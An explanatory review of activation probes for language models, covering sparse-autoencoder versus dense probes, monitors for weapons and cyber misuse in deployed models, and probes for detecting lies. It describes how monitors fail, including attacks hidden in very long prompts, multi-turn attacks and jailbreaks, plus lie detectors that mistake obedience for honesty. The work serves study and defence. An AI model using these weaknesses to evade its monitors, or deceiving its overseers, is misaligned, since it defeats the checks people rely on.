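Among eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer ones performed slightly better in probing, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

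### Probes that use every token

A classifier that uses only the last token can miss evidence from earlier in a text. In 2024, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that take each feature's maximum strength over all tokens. Their baseline took the maximum of each entry of the raw activation over all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that this baseline is too weak, because a single entry of an activation has no particular meaning, and neither does its maximum.

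They built a better one, an attention-pooled probe, which learns two lists of weights. The list q decides how much each token counts, and the list v detects the property:

aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / (exp(q · h₁) + … + exp(q · hₙ))

score = a₁(v · h₁) + a₂(v · h₂) + … + aₙ(v · hₙ)

The weights aₜ are positive and add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average over the tokens, with the informative ones counting most.

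SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking the maximum over tokens raised this share to 19.6% while the baselines still used only the last token, but it fell to 8.7% once the baselines included attention-pooled probes. The test covered 60 datasets, so the drop reflects only a handful of them. It still removes more than half of the apparent advantage of sparse features, and Subhash and Josh say the same thing happened repeatedly during the project.

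### Finding flaws in datasets

SAE probes looked more promising for checking the data itself. CoLA is a widely used collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. In the largest SAE, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that fires on ungrammatical text and predicts the labels with an AUC of 0.76. Many of the sentences where the feature's predictions differed from the labels were ungrammatical but labelled as grammatical.

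The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences and took the majority vote. By this standard, 25% of the labels were wrong. An earlier check with human speakers had found 13% disagreement, so the true rate is uncertain. On the sentences where the vote contradicted the label, the single feature was the most accurate classifier, followed by an SAE probe on 128 features, with logistic regression well behind. This is plausibly because a single feature has almost nothing to fit, so it cannot learn the mistakes in its training labels. But over all sentences the three were about equally accurate, so the single feature must have done worse where the labels were right.

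An ordinary logistic regression probe trained on the flawed labels also flagged sentences wrongly labelled as grammatical, so noticing the problem did not require an SAE. An ordinary probe also revealed the formatting difference in the dataset where AI texts tended to end in a full stop. When the researchers ran it over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, it scored punctuation highest.

Subhash and Josh still found the work considerably easier with SAEs, because the public website Neuronpedia already provides examples and labels for each feature. They also expect the ordinary probe to miss some flaws, because it has a single direction and its highest-scoring texts mostly show its strongest cue. An SAE probe lists the second and third cues separately.

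### Detecting harmful intent despite new jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues studied a single task in more depth. Their probes had to detect prompts that ask for something harmful, including prompts with a jailbreak (text meant to get around a model's refusals). A prompt counted as harmful even if the jailbreak got the model to comply.

The experiment used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and 4,046 training prompts. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The training set included four kinds of jailbreak. The shifted test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources and two jailbreaks absent from training. Both sets also contained harmful-looking requests made harmless, for example by asking only for the number of words in the text. The shifted set used different versions of this trick, such as asking the model to repeat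 the text in capitals.

The dense probe reached an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted set. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about five features or more, an SAE probe came close to the dense probe on familiar data but lost more accuracy on the shifted set, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Smith and colleagues suspected that their SAEs lacked the right features because they had not been trained on real conversations. Training them further on chats closed only about half of the gap.

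In another test, they fitted a dense probe to the SAE's reconstruction ĥ instead of the original activation h. This probe can use every feature, so any loss must come from reconstruction error rather than from limiting the probe to a few features. The table gives the loss in AUC compared with the ordinary dense probe.

| SAE | Training data | Similar test data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
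| Trained further on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Discarding information in the SAE made little difference on familiar data, but the loss was 16 to 27 times larger on shifted data. An SAE can therefore pass a check on ordinary test data and still lack information that a probe will need when users find a new jailbreak.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The dense probe scored 0.999, so the task could show that SAE probes were worse or equal, but left almost no room to show that they were better. Smith and colleagues had also used SAE features to clean the data. One of the features that best separated the classes responded to question marks, which led them to notice that only the harmless set contained questions. Without the correction, the dense probe might also have learned this difference and done worse on the shifted set.

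### Why the SAE probes lost

Smith and colleagues offer four explanations and suspect that several apply:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help a sparse probe.
- The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts in a distorted form.
- Some of the relevant directions may be missing from its dictionary altogether.
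- The dictionary may represent spurious cues just as well as real ones, so a probe with few features has no particular reason to choose the real ones.

Better training could fix distorted or missing features, and removing suspicious features could deal with spurious cues. But if harmful intent is not made up of a few concepts, the problem is with the method itself.

The team decided to deprioritise research on understanding and improving SAEs, but to keep existing ones as a tool. It planned to turn to other topics, including models deliberately trained to deceive and comparisons between models. Smith and colleagues call the probing results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify this decision. They also cite Kantamneni and colleagues' work, and other groups' disappointing results when using SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them. The few clear successes mostly involved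 narrow tasks with simple concepts. Smith and colleagues argue that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat baselines.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected to part of this reasoning. He argued that even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly, a probe on a few of its features might not generalise better than a dense one. The experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, which is a separate question from how good SAEs are. Marks considers it a fairer test of interpretability to let people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones a probe may use. The pruning test by Kantamneni and colleagues comes close to this, with a language model in place of a person, and it produced only small gains.

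Neel Nanda, a co-author of both studies, replied to Marks that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so a large gap between SAEs and ordinary probes counts against SAEs whatever its cause. Both can be right, because the cause hardly matters for choosing a classifier but matters a great deal for deciding whether better SAEs would help.

Marks's objection also doesn't apply to the test on reconstructions, which involved no sparse classifier and still showed a loss. Synthetic data gives further evidence. The steering benchmark *AXBENCH* (2025) also tests concept detection on labelled synthetic texts, but nobody knows the true features of the model that processes them. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses synthetic activations whose true features are known.

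Ordinary probes detected the 4,096 most frequent of these features with an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that are correct) and recall (the share of positive examples that the classifier flags). Each target in this test is a single true feature, which a perfect SAE would have matched, so the first of Smith and colleagues' explanations cannot apply. However, the probes had perfect labels and a sample of two million activations, far more than most practical projects have.

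A commenter on the post by Subhash and Josh raised a different problem, its use of one layer for every task. If a model doesn't represent a concept as a few features in that layer, a dense probe can still combine many weakly related features, but a sparse probe cannot. Someone replied that this does somewhat favour dense probes, but expected the effect to be small. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a particle physics model. A linear probe predicted errors in the estimated direction of a neutrino with an AUC of 0.925, but no single SAE feature passed the validation tests for this task.

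Dense probes also have limits. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests them on new combinations of familiar concepts and finds that they can fail when a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. For example, suppose an activation has two entries, and concept A adds (1, 0), B adds (0, 1) and C adds (1, 1). C alone then produces the same activation as A and B together, so no probe can tell the two cases apart. A method that looks for the smallest set of concepts behind each activation would choose C, which is right if few concepts usually occur at once. The paper therefore recommends improving sparse methods rather than abandoning them.

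### A positive result, and what may explain it

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They used SAEs for three Gemma 2 models to detect jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text. They added up each feature's strength over all tokens, set the total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and fitted a logistic regression to the results. In toxicity detection across several languages, this classifier scored an F1 of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for a probe on the raw activation.

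Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the baseline in this comparison used only the last token, while the SAE classifier used all of them. Their own test with attention-pooled probes shows how much such a difference can matter. They also tried turning feature strengths into zeros and ones, which didn't help significantly.

Lamsiyah and colleagues agree that baselines matter but caution that they may not explain the whole disagreement, since the studies also differ in data, feature selection and classifiers. Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the type of task also matters. Settling the question would require an experiment that gives a dense probe all the tokens of the same toxicity data.

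The best classifier from Gallifant and colleagues also doesn't test the original hypothesis, because it uses the whole dictionary of 16,000 to 131,000 features instead of a few. When they kept only the 10 to 50 features with the largest difference in means, F1 on toxicity fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. But in tests that included transfer between languages, the small sets had a higher average score than the whole dictionary, and their scores varied less. This is some evidence that a few features generalise better than the whole dictionary, but not that they generalise better than an ordinary probe, whose scores also varied less than the whole dictionary's.

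The researchers also used SAE features to predict whether a model would answer a factual question correctly. Features from the 2-billion-parameter model predicted the correctness of the 9-billion-parameter chat model about as well as the larger model's own features. F1 was above 80% when the question came with the right context, and fell by about 20% when the context was altered. SAE features generally beat the raw activations on this task too.

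### When examples are few or artificial

People who want to detect rare misbehaviour may have few real examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to recognise spam from one to ten spam emails. Adding 1,750 ordinary emails, instead of using equal numbers of spam and ordinary emails, raised the AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on average. An SAE with more features but fewer active at once did worse, which supports the earlier finding about sparsity.

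They then asked a language model to write additional spam. Doubling the number of examples in this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. With 10 or 20 times as many, performance fell on average, probably because the probes began to learn the language model's style. SAE probes, however, kept improving. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave them 1,024 features each, so having very few features can't explain the improvement.

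One of the first commercial uses of SAE probes offers similar evidence. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that detect personal information for the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. SAE probes trained on synthetic data worked much better on real data than other probes did, and Goodfire says they also did better on non-English and noisy data. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in this result. But the shift from synthetic to real text is common, and the eight shifted datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues did not include it. This shift is the most promising place to look for a real advantage from SAE probes.

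### Giving up accuracy to see the reasons

A team may also choose an SAE probe knowing that it is less accurate. Tatsat and Shater (2026) do so in *Beyond the Black Box*, which describes a system for monitoring AI agents. They work at Barclays, a bank where staff may have to explain an alarm to an auditor. One of their probes predicts, before each step, whether the agent needs an external tool such as a search or a calculator. Another predicts whether the tool call is low, medium or high risk. The table compares probes on raw activations with SAE probes, first on new examples from the training source and then on a different benchmark.

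| Test | Gemma 3 27B, raw | Gemma 3 27B, SAE | GPT-OSS 20B, raw | GPT-OSS 20B, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool needed, same source | 81.0% | 71.4% | 81.8% | 75.3% |
| Risk level, same source | 96.3% | 88.5% | 94.0% | 90.3% |
| Tool needed, new benchmark | 81.9% | 77.7% | 84.7% | 87.6% |
| Risk level, new benchmark | 52.9% | 43.7% | 52.2% | 46.6% |

The raw probe does better in seven of the eight comparisons. On familiar data, SAE probes make about 65 to 96 more mistakes than the raw probe per 1,000 decisions about whether a tool is needed. On risk, a rule that always answered "low" would score within two percentage points of the SAE probes, because about 89% of the GPT-OSS steps and 87% of the Gemma steps were low-risk.

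In return, an auditor can see which features contributed to a warning. For risk in Gemma, the top features have informative labels about passwords, logins and account security. For tool need, the labels include "punctuation, numbers, list sequences" and "high-freq common words, punctuation". These explain little and may mean that the probe relies on a spurious cue, which would be useful to know but a reason to distrust the probe. An auditor would also have to test the labels, since they can be wrong.

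Deleting the top ten features changed the GPT-OSS probe's answer in 4 of 10 test steps. Gemma's probe uses 2,000 features, and deleting the top 200 changed only 1 of 10 answers. A short list of features therefore explains the GPT-OSS probe fairly well but leaves out most of what determines the Gemma probe's answers. Tatsat and Shater note that these deletions test the probe and not the agent, whose tool calls may have different causes.

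A bank could run both probes, using the raw probe to raise alarms and the SAE probe's features to suggest reasons for them. But the features would explain the SAE probe's score, so they wouldn't help when only the raw probe raises an alarm.

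## Do probes work as monitors of misuse in deployed models?

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding new jailbreaks. Developers therefore add monitors. These classifiers check conversations for a defined kind of misuse, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and can block the answer. A second language model can do this job well, but it has to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic's first such system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that a monitor as capable as the main model could double the cost.

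A probe avoids most of this computation because the monitored model has already produced the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 entries per activation. A linear probe on every layer needs one multiplication and one addition per entry, which comes to 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate language model with four billion parameters, small by current standards, needs about eight billion, some 21,000 times as many. A probe can also score an answer as the model writes it, whereas a separate classifier must first process each new token itself.

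Only someone with access to a model's activations can run a probe on it, and each new model needs a new probe because a probe's weights fit only one model. The monitors in this section use dense probes, which also outperformed SAE probes when Smith and colleagues tested both on detecting harmful intent.

### From token scores to one verdict

A linear probe gives every token a score, sₜ = w · hₜ + b, but a monitor needs one verdict on the whole text. Combining the scores is called pooling, and three simple ways to do it are:

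mean: (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

maximum: the largest of s₁, s₂, …, sₙ

moving average: mₜ = 0.5sₜ + 0.5mₜ₋₁, starting from m₀ = 0, and then the largest mₜ

Averaging a probe's scores across all tokens can hide a harmful request in a long input. Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens that score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens the mean is 2, which is clearly suspicious. In a prompt of a million tokens it is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 a harmless prompt would get.

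Attention pooling, the weighted average from the previous section, delays this problem but doesn't remove it. If each harmful token counts 150 times as much as an ordinary one, the request has 99% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 1.5% in the long one.

Using the maximum token score has the opposite weakness, because false alarms become more likely as prompts get longer. If one harmless token in 100,000 gets a high score by chance, a harmless prompt of 200 tokens has a 0.2% chance of setting off the monitor. One of a million tokens contains about ten such tokens and will almost certainly set it off.

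A single token that scores 1 among zeros raises the moving average to only 0.5, while five in a row raise it to 0.97. A high average therefore requires high scores on several neighbouring tokens, but low scores elsewhere in the text can't cancel them out.

### Probes against separate classifiers

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much accuracy a developer loses by using a monitor that needs less compute (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). They trained monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which asked for information about biological weapons. They then tested the monitors on about 6,500 harmful prompts, including 2,500 that people had written to get past an earlier system, and on harmless prompts, many of which looked suspicious.

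The ordinary AUC is a poor measure of a monitor, because a monitor is useful only if it rarely flags harmless prompts. Suppose 1% of harmless prompts score above every harmful one and the other 99% score below them all. The AUC is then 0.99, but a monitor allowed to flag only 0.1% of harmless prompts would detect no harmful ones. The team therefore measured detection across false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

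Besides the mean and moving-average probes, the researchers tested a suffix probe, which adds a question to the prompt asking whether the text contains harmful biological information and uses the activation at the end of that question. They also retrained a copy of the model's final layer as a classifier, leaving the original unchanged. The table shows how much compute each method uses as a share of the monitored model's compute. Several of these figures are illustrative because the true values depend on confidential details of the model.

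| Monitor | Extra compute | Detection, compared with separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Worse than the smallest, which costs 0.6% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between those that cost 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between those that cost 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About equal to one that costs 25% |

Changing the pooling from a mean to a moving average improved the probe as much as making a separate classifier several times larger. Retraining up to 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement. The retrained layers did better on unfamiliar test prompts than expected from their results on the training data. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think the larger model's activations help the classifier generalise, which would be a reason to use them even if compute were unlimited.

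However, the comparison may overstate how well the low-compute methods perform relative to separate classifiers. The classifiers came from models trained on an amount of data proportional to their size, and longer training could have made them stronger without increasing the compute needed to run them.

### Long prompts in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests closely resemble defensive security work and ordinary programming, so a monitor can easily flag legitimate users. The training set had only 3,175 prompts, nearly all short. Every test set differed from the training data in some way.

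The most damaging difference was length. The researchers made long test prompts by surrounding a short request with code from software repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table shows how often several monitors flagged harmless prompts and missed attacks.

| Monitor | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
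|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Rolling attention probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
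| AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

The two linear probes differ only in pooling. The one that uses the mean missed nearly every long attack. The one that uses the moving average caught nearly all of them but flagged one in seven harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security. The attention probe flagged no harmless long prompts but missed 88% of the long attacks, contrary to Kramár and colleagues' description at one point of its trouble with long inputs as flagging too much.

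Their new designs first pass each activation hₜ through a small neural network, giving a shorter vector yₜ. In MultiMax, several lists of weights v₁ to vₘ, called heads, each contribute their highest score anywhere in the prompt:

score = maxₜ(v₁ · yₜ) + maxₜ(v₂ · yₜ) + … + maxₜ(vₘ · yₜ)

This keeps a short request from disappearing in a long text, but it can set off the false alarms described above. One version with 20 heads missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The more conservative rolling attention probe computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average. Kramár and colleagues chose this probe for their further experiments.

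Another design came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the best-scoring versions. It tried about 2,500 probes and independently arrived at something like MultiMax. Its scoring included some long prompts, so this design was chosen using information about the shift that was not used for the others.

Adding long prompts to the training data also solved the length problem. An ordinary attention probe trained this way missed 1.3% of long attacks instead of 88%, and its weighted error was slightly lower than that of the new designs. But training cost 22 times as much, because activations for so many million-token prompts do not fit in the chips' memory. On public datasets with no shift between training and use, ordinary attention probes did about as well as any other design. The new pooling methods are therefore mainly a way to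 avoid training on every condition that will occur in deployment.

The rolling attention probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks in testing, in which a conversation becomes harmful over several messages. The training set contained only 41 such attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation takes varied training data as well as a good design. The choice of design mattered much more than the random starting point for training. Picking the best of 100 starting points typically lowered the error by 0.3 percentage points, while the gap between the best design and the mean-pooled linear probe was 3.9 points.

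### Is the probe better than the language model?

The answer depends on how much a missed attack counts. The weighted error in the table counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and gives the least weight to false alarms on harmless security questions. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than every probe, although the paper's text says one of the probes beat all the language models. Under an earlier weighting, which counted missed attacks a fifth as much, the rolling attention probe had an error of 0.88% and Flash had 1.32%.

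The probe and Flash also make different mistakes. The probe flagged 6.7% of short, harmless security questions, such as requests to explain a historical breach, while Flash flagged 14.1%. Flash was much better at detecting multi-turn attacks. A developer who mainly wants to avoid annoying security professionals might reasonably prefer the probe, which costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

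Combining the probe with Flash worked better than using either alone. In this arrangement, called a cascade, the probe decides cases with clearly high or low scores and sends the uncertain ones to Flash. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The cost clearly fell, but how much the error improved is uncertain, because Kramár and colleagues give the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and 3% in another, and the confidence intervals for most settings overlap.

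Google has since drawn on these findings to add probes for cyber misuse to public versions of Gemini. The error rates above come from test sets, not from the deployed probes. The experiments also covered only prompts, so they don't show how well the same designs would catch harm that first appears in the model's answer.

### A cascade in numbers

The simplest cascade has one threshold. A probe screens all traffic and sends everything above the threshold to a more expensive classifier, which decides whether to block. If the probe costs c₁, the classifier costs c₂, and the probe passes on a fraction f of the traffic, the average cost is:

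c = c₁ + f · c₂

If a probe uses 0.1% of the main model's compute and passes 5% of exchanges to a classifier that uses 25%, the total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 25%, or 1.35%. The classifier accounts for nearly all of that, so reducing the probe's compute further would save almost nothing, while halving the number of exchanges it passes on would nearly halve the total.

The accuracy of a probe's flags depends heavily on the base rate, the share of traffic that is harmful. Suppose 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, and the probe flags 95% of these and 5% of the harmless ones. It would pass on 95 harmful exchanges and about 50,000 harmless ones. If it blocked every flagged exchange instead of passing it on, it would block more than 500 harmless exchanges for each harmful one.

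Now suppose the classifier flags 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. It blocks about 90 attacks and 500 harmless exchanges. Only 0.06% of all traffic gets blocked, which sounds excellent, but five out of six blocks are mistakes. The same two classifiers look very different at other base rates:

| Harmful exchanges per million | Attacks blocked | Harmless exchanges blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
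|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 902 | 500 | 64% |

These figures hold only if the classifier does as well on the exchanges it receives as on ordinary traffic. It probably does worse, because the probe sends it the harmless exchanges that look most suspicious. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of them instead of 1%, it would block 2,500 harmless exchanges.

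The probe also limits what the cascade can catch, because the classifier never receives the five attacks that the probe missed. But Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade can be slightly more accurate than its classifier alone. They attribute this to the two monitors making different mistakes: at a low enough threshold, the probe filters out many harmless prompts that the classifier would have flagged and very few attacks. With the moving-average probe or the retrained layer in front, their system used less than a tenth as much compute as the classifier alone, with no significant loss of performance.

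### Anthropic's probe-first system

Anthropic's 2026 system applies these ideas to detecting misuse related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe scores the conversation token by token as the model answers, but the training labels describe whole exchanges, which makes training harder. Two exchanges can share a harmless opening before one turns harmful, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout that opening.

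Cunningham, Wei and colleagues fixed this by weighting each token's contribution to the training loss by the exponential of its score. Low-scoring tokens then add little to the loss, so the probe can give the opening of a harmful exchange a low score with little penalty. A high score anywhere in a harmless exchange adds a lot to the loss. They also averaged scores over 16 neighbouring tokens so that a single spike would not block an answer. The probe performed best with both changes and activations from every layer of the model.

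The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract harmful information, with every monitor set to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chats. The probe nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and beat a classifier about a third of that size. Combining the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the two text classifiers, whose errors were more alike.

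In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The system judges those on a combined score, weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the classifier. Anthropic ran the system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on its verdicts. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. The table compares this system with three earlier designs.

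| System | Relative compute | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The system with a probe uses about one-eighth of the compute of the best system without one. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the remaining overhead at roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the older figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations in the original study. In the newer comparison, the first-generation design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, and the two designs in between had lower rates than the one with the probe.

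Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts against the final system. They had found five in 569,000 attempts against the cascade without a probe. At that rate, they would have found about 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one doesn't show that the probe made the system safer. All the systems described here remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt their prompts to a monitor.

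### How many false alarms to accept

Anthropic has since extended this approach to cyber misuse. It introduced six probes for that purpose with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Cyber Security News. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the version used for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. A probe passes any traffic related to cybersecurity to a language model, which decides whether to flag it, taking the probe's output into account. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of being refused, so a user whose request is flagged by mistake still gets an answer, though of somewhat lower quality.

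This makes it easier to accept more false alarms, and Anthropic does so deliberately. It sorts cyber requests into four categories, from prohibited uses such as writing ransomware to benign ones such as fixing known flaws. It sets the threshold so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through, and calls the harmless requests this blocks a "safety margin". The Hacker News (2026) reported that when Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its safeguards switched to the older model in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure counts whole sessions and includes justified blocks, so it isn't comparable with the 0.05% of refused queries above. But it suggests that the burden on users depends on the policy behind the threshold as well as on the quality of the classifier.

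Among legitimate users, blocking mostly affects those whose work resembles an attack. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and tests of whether a flaw is exploitable. It lets security professionals apply for access with less blocking.

### Does the probe detect harm itself?

The deployments show that a probe can monitor for a defined harm with very little compute and an error rate the developer finds acceptable. Anthropic goes further and compares the signals in the activations to "Claude's gut intuitions" about whether a request is harmful. The deployments don't show that the probe's direction represents harm, because a probe that responded to a mixture of topic, wording and typical jailbreak style could produce the same figures.

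Some evidence suggests that probes respond to a request's topic rather than to misuse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Topic can't fully explain what probes flag, though, because the Gemini probe flagged more than 90% of short attacks but fewer than 7% of harmless security questions.

What counts as misuse also depends partly on company policy. Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 blocked more often, but it still blocks the same search in compiled programs because attackers use it more than defenders do. When a company changes such a policy, the correct label for the same request can change. A probe trained on the company's labels learns the policy that applied when the requests were labeled.

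A probe can fail in use even when the activations contain the concept. The Gemini probe missed 99% of long attacks when its token scores were averaged, but caught nearly all of them with a different pooling method.

A company that only wants to block a listed set of requests doesn't need to know what its probe represents, as long as it keeps testing the probe on new traffic. It can write down the policy, label examples and count the probe's mistakes. This is much harder for a property such as deception, because it is unclear how to label the examples.

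## Can probes detect when a model is lying?

Lies are harder to label than requests for help with a weapon. A reviewer can usually recognize such a request from the text alone, but whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. If a model answers a hazardous question with "I do not know the answer," the reply is a lie only if the model does know, and nothing in the conversation shows whether it does.

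Much of the research follows Liars' Bench, a 2025 test set by Kretschmar and colleagues, in counting a statement as a lie when the model believes it is false. In practice, researchers treat a model as believing whatever it says consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. This definition separates lies from honest mistakes, but to label each statement, researchers have to ask a question neutrally, ask it again under pressure, and compare the answers.

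The lies are also mostly artificial, because researchers have no large collection of spontaneous lies and usually instruct a model to lie instead. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), for example, counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and got wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. A probe trained on such data may learn to recognise the instruction rather than the lie, and at least one lie detector barely separated spontaneous lies from truthful answers.

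### Building a probe from two instructions

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) introduced the best-known deception probe, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) describes and extends the method. The method starts with short factual statements, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. Each statement appears twice as the model's reply, once after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once after the same instruction with "deceptive" in place of "honest". The researchers insert the statement themselves, so the two replies are identical.

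They then drop the last five tokens of each reply, so that it stops at a point like "The blue whale is the", where it could still end truthfully or falsely. This way, the probe can't rely on whether the statement is true. They store the activation for each remaining token and fit a logistic regression to predict which instruction the model received. They aim to capture the intention to deceive, whatever the topic.

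The probe scores a new reply by averaging its scores over the tokens, which can hide a short lie in a long reply, just as averaging hid attacks in long prompts. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all replies instead of from each reply's average score. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies.

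Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 versions of this probe on Gemma 2 9B to see which design choices affect its performance. The pair of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation, while the layer, the set of facts and the tokens each explained less than 3%. The team concludes that the probes detect intent, not content. But the result would be the same if the probes detected anything else that differs between the instructions, such as playing a character.

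### Mistaking obedience for honesty

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on role-play. They had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Each character answered about 100 yes-or-no questions that the same models answered correctly as ordinary assistants. The table gives the AUC for Llama 3.3 70B.

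| What the training data contrasts | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions (an older method) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| Stories with a motive for honesty or for deception | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
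| Answers to "Did you lie?" after honest replies and lies | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements outside a conversation | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

When all the false answers follow a character's prompt and all the true ones follow the ordinary assistant's, a probe can tell them apart by detecting the character alone. Von Klinski and colleagues removed this clue by placing both answers after the character's prompt. The Goldowsky-Dill probe then fell below chance, meaning it tended to rate the true answer as more deceptive than the false one.

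A true statement from a flat-earther is also less likely than a false one, contradicts the character's beliefs, and breaks the instruction to play the part. The researchers built a separate test for each of these differences. In the instruction test, for example, the model has to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)" with "[11]". Seven of the eight earlier probes rated the wrong answer in square brackets as more truthful, apparently because they had learned to associate following instructions with honesty. The eighth did not, but it gave reversed results in other tests, including an AUC of 0 in the test of the character's beliefs.

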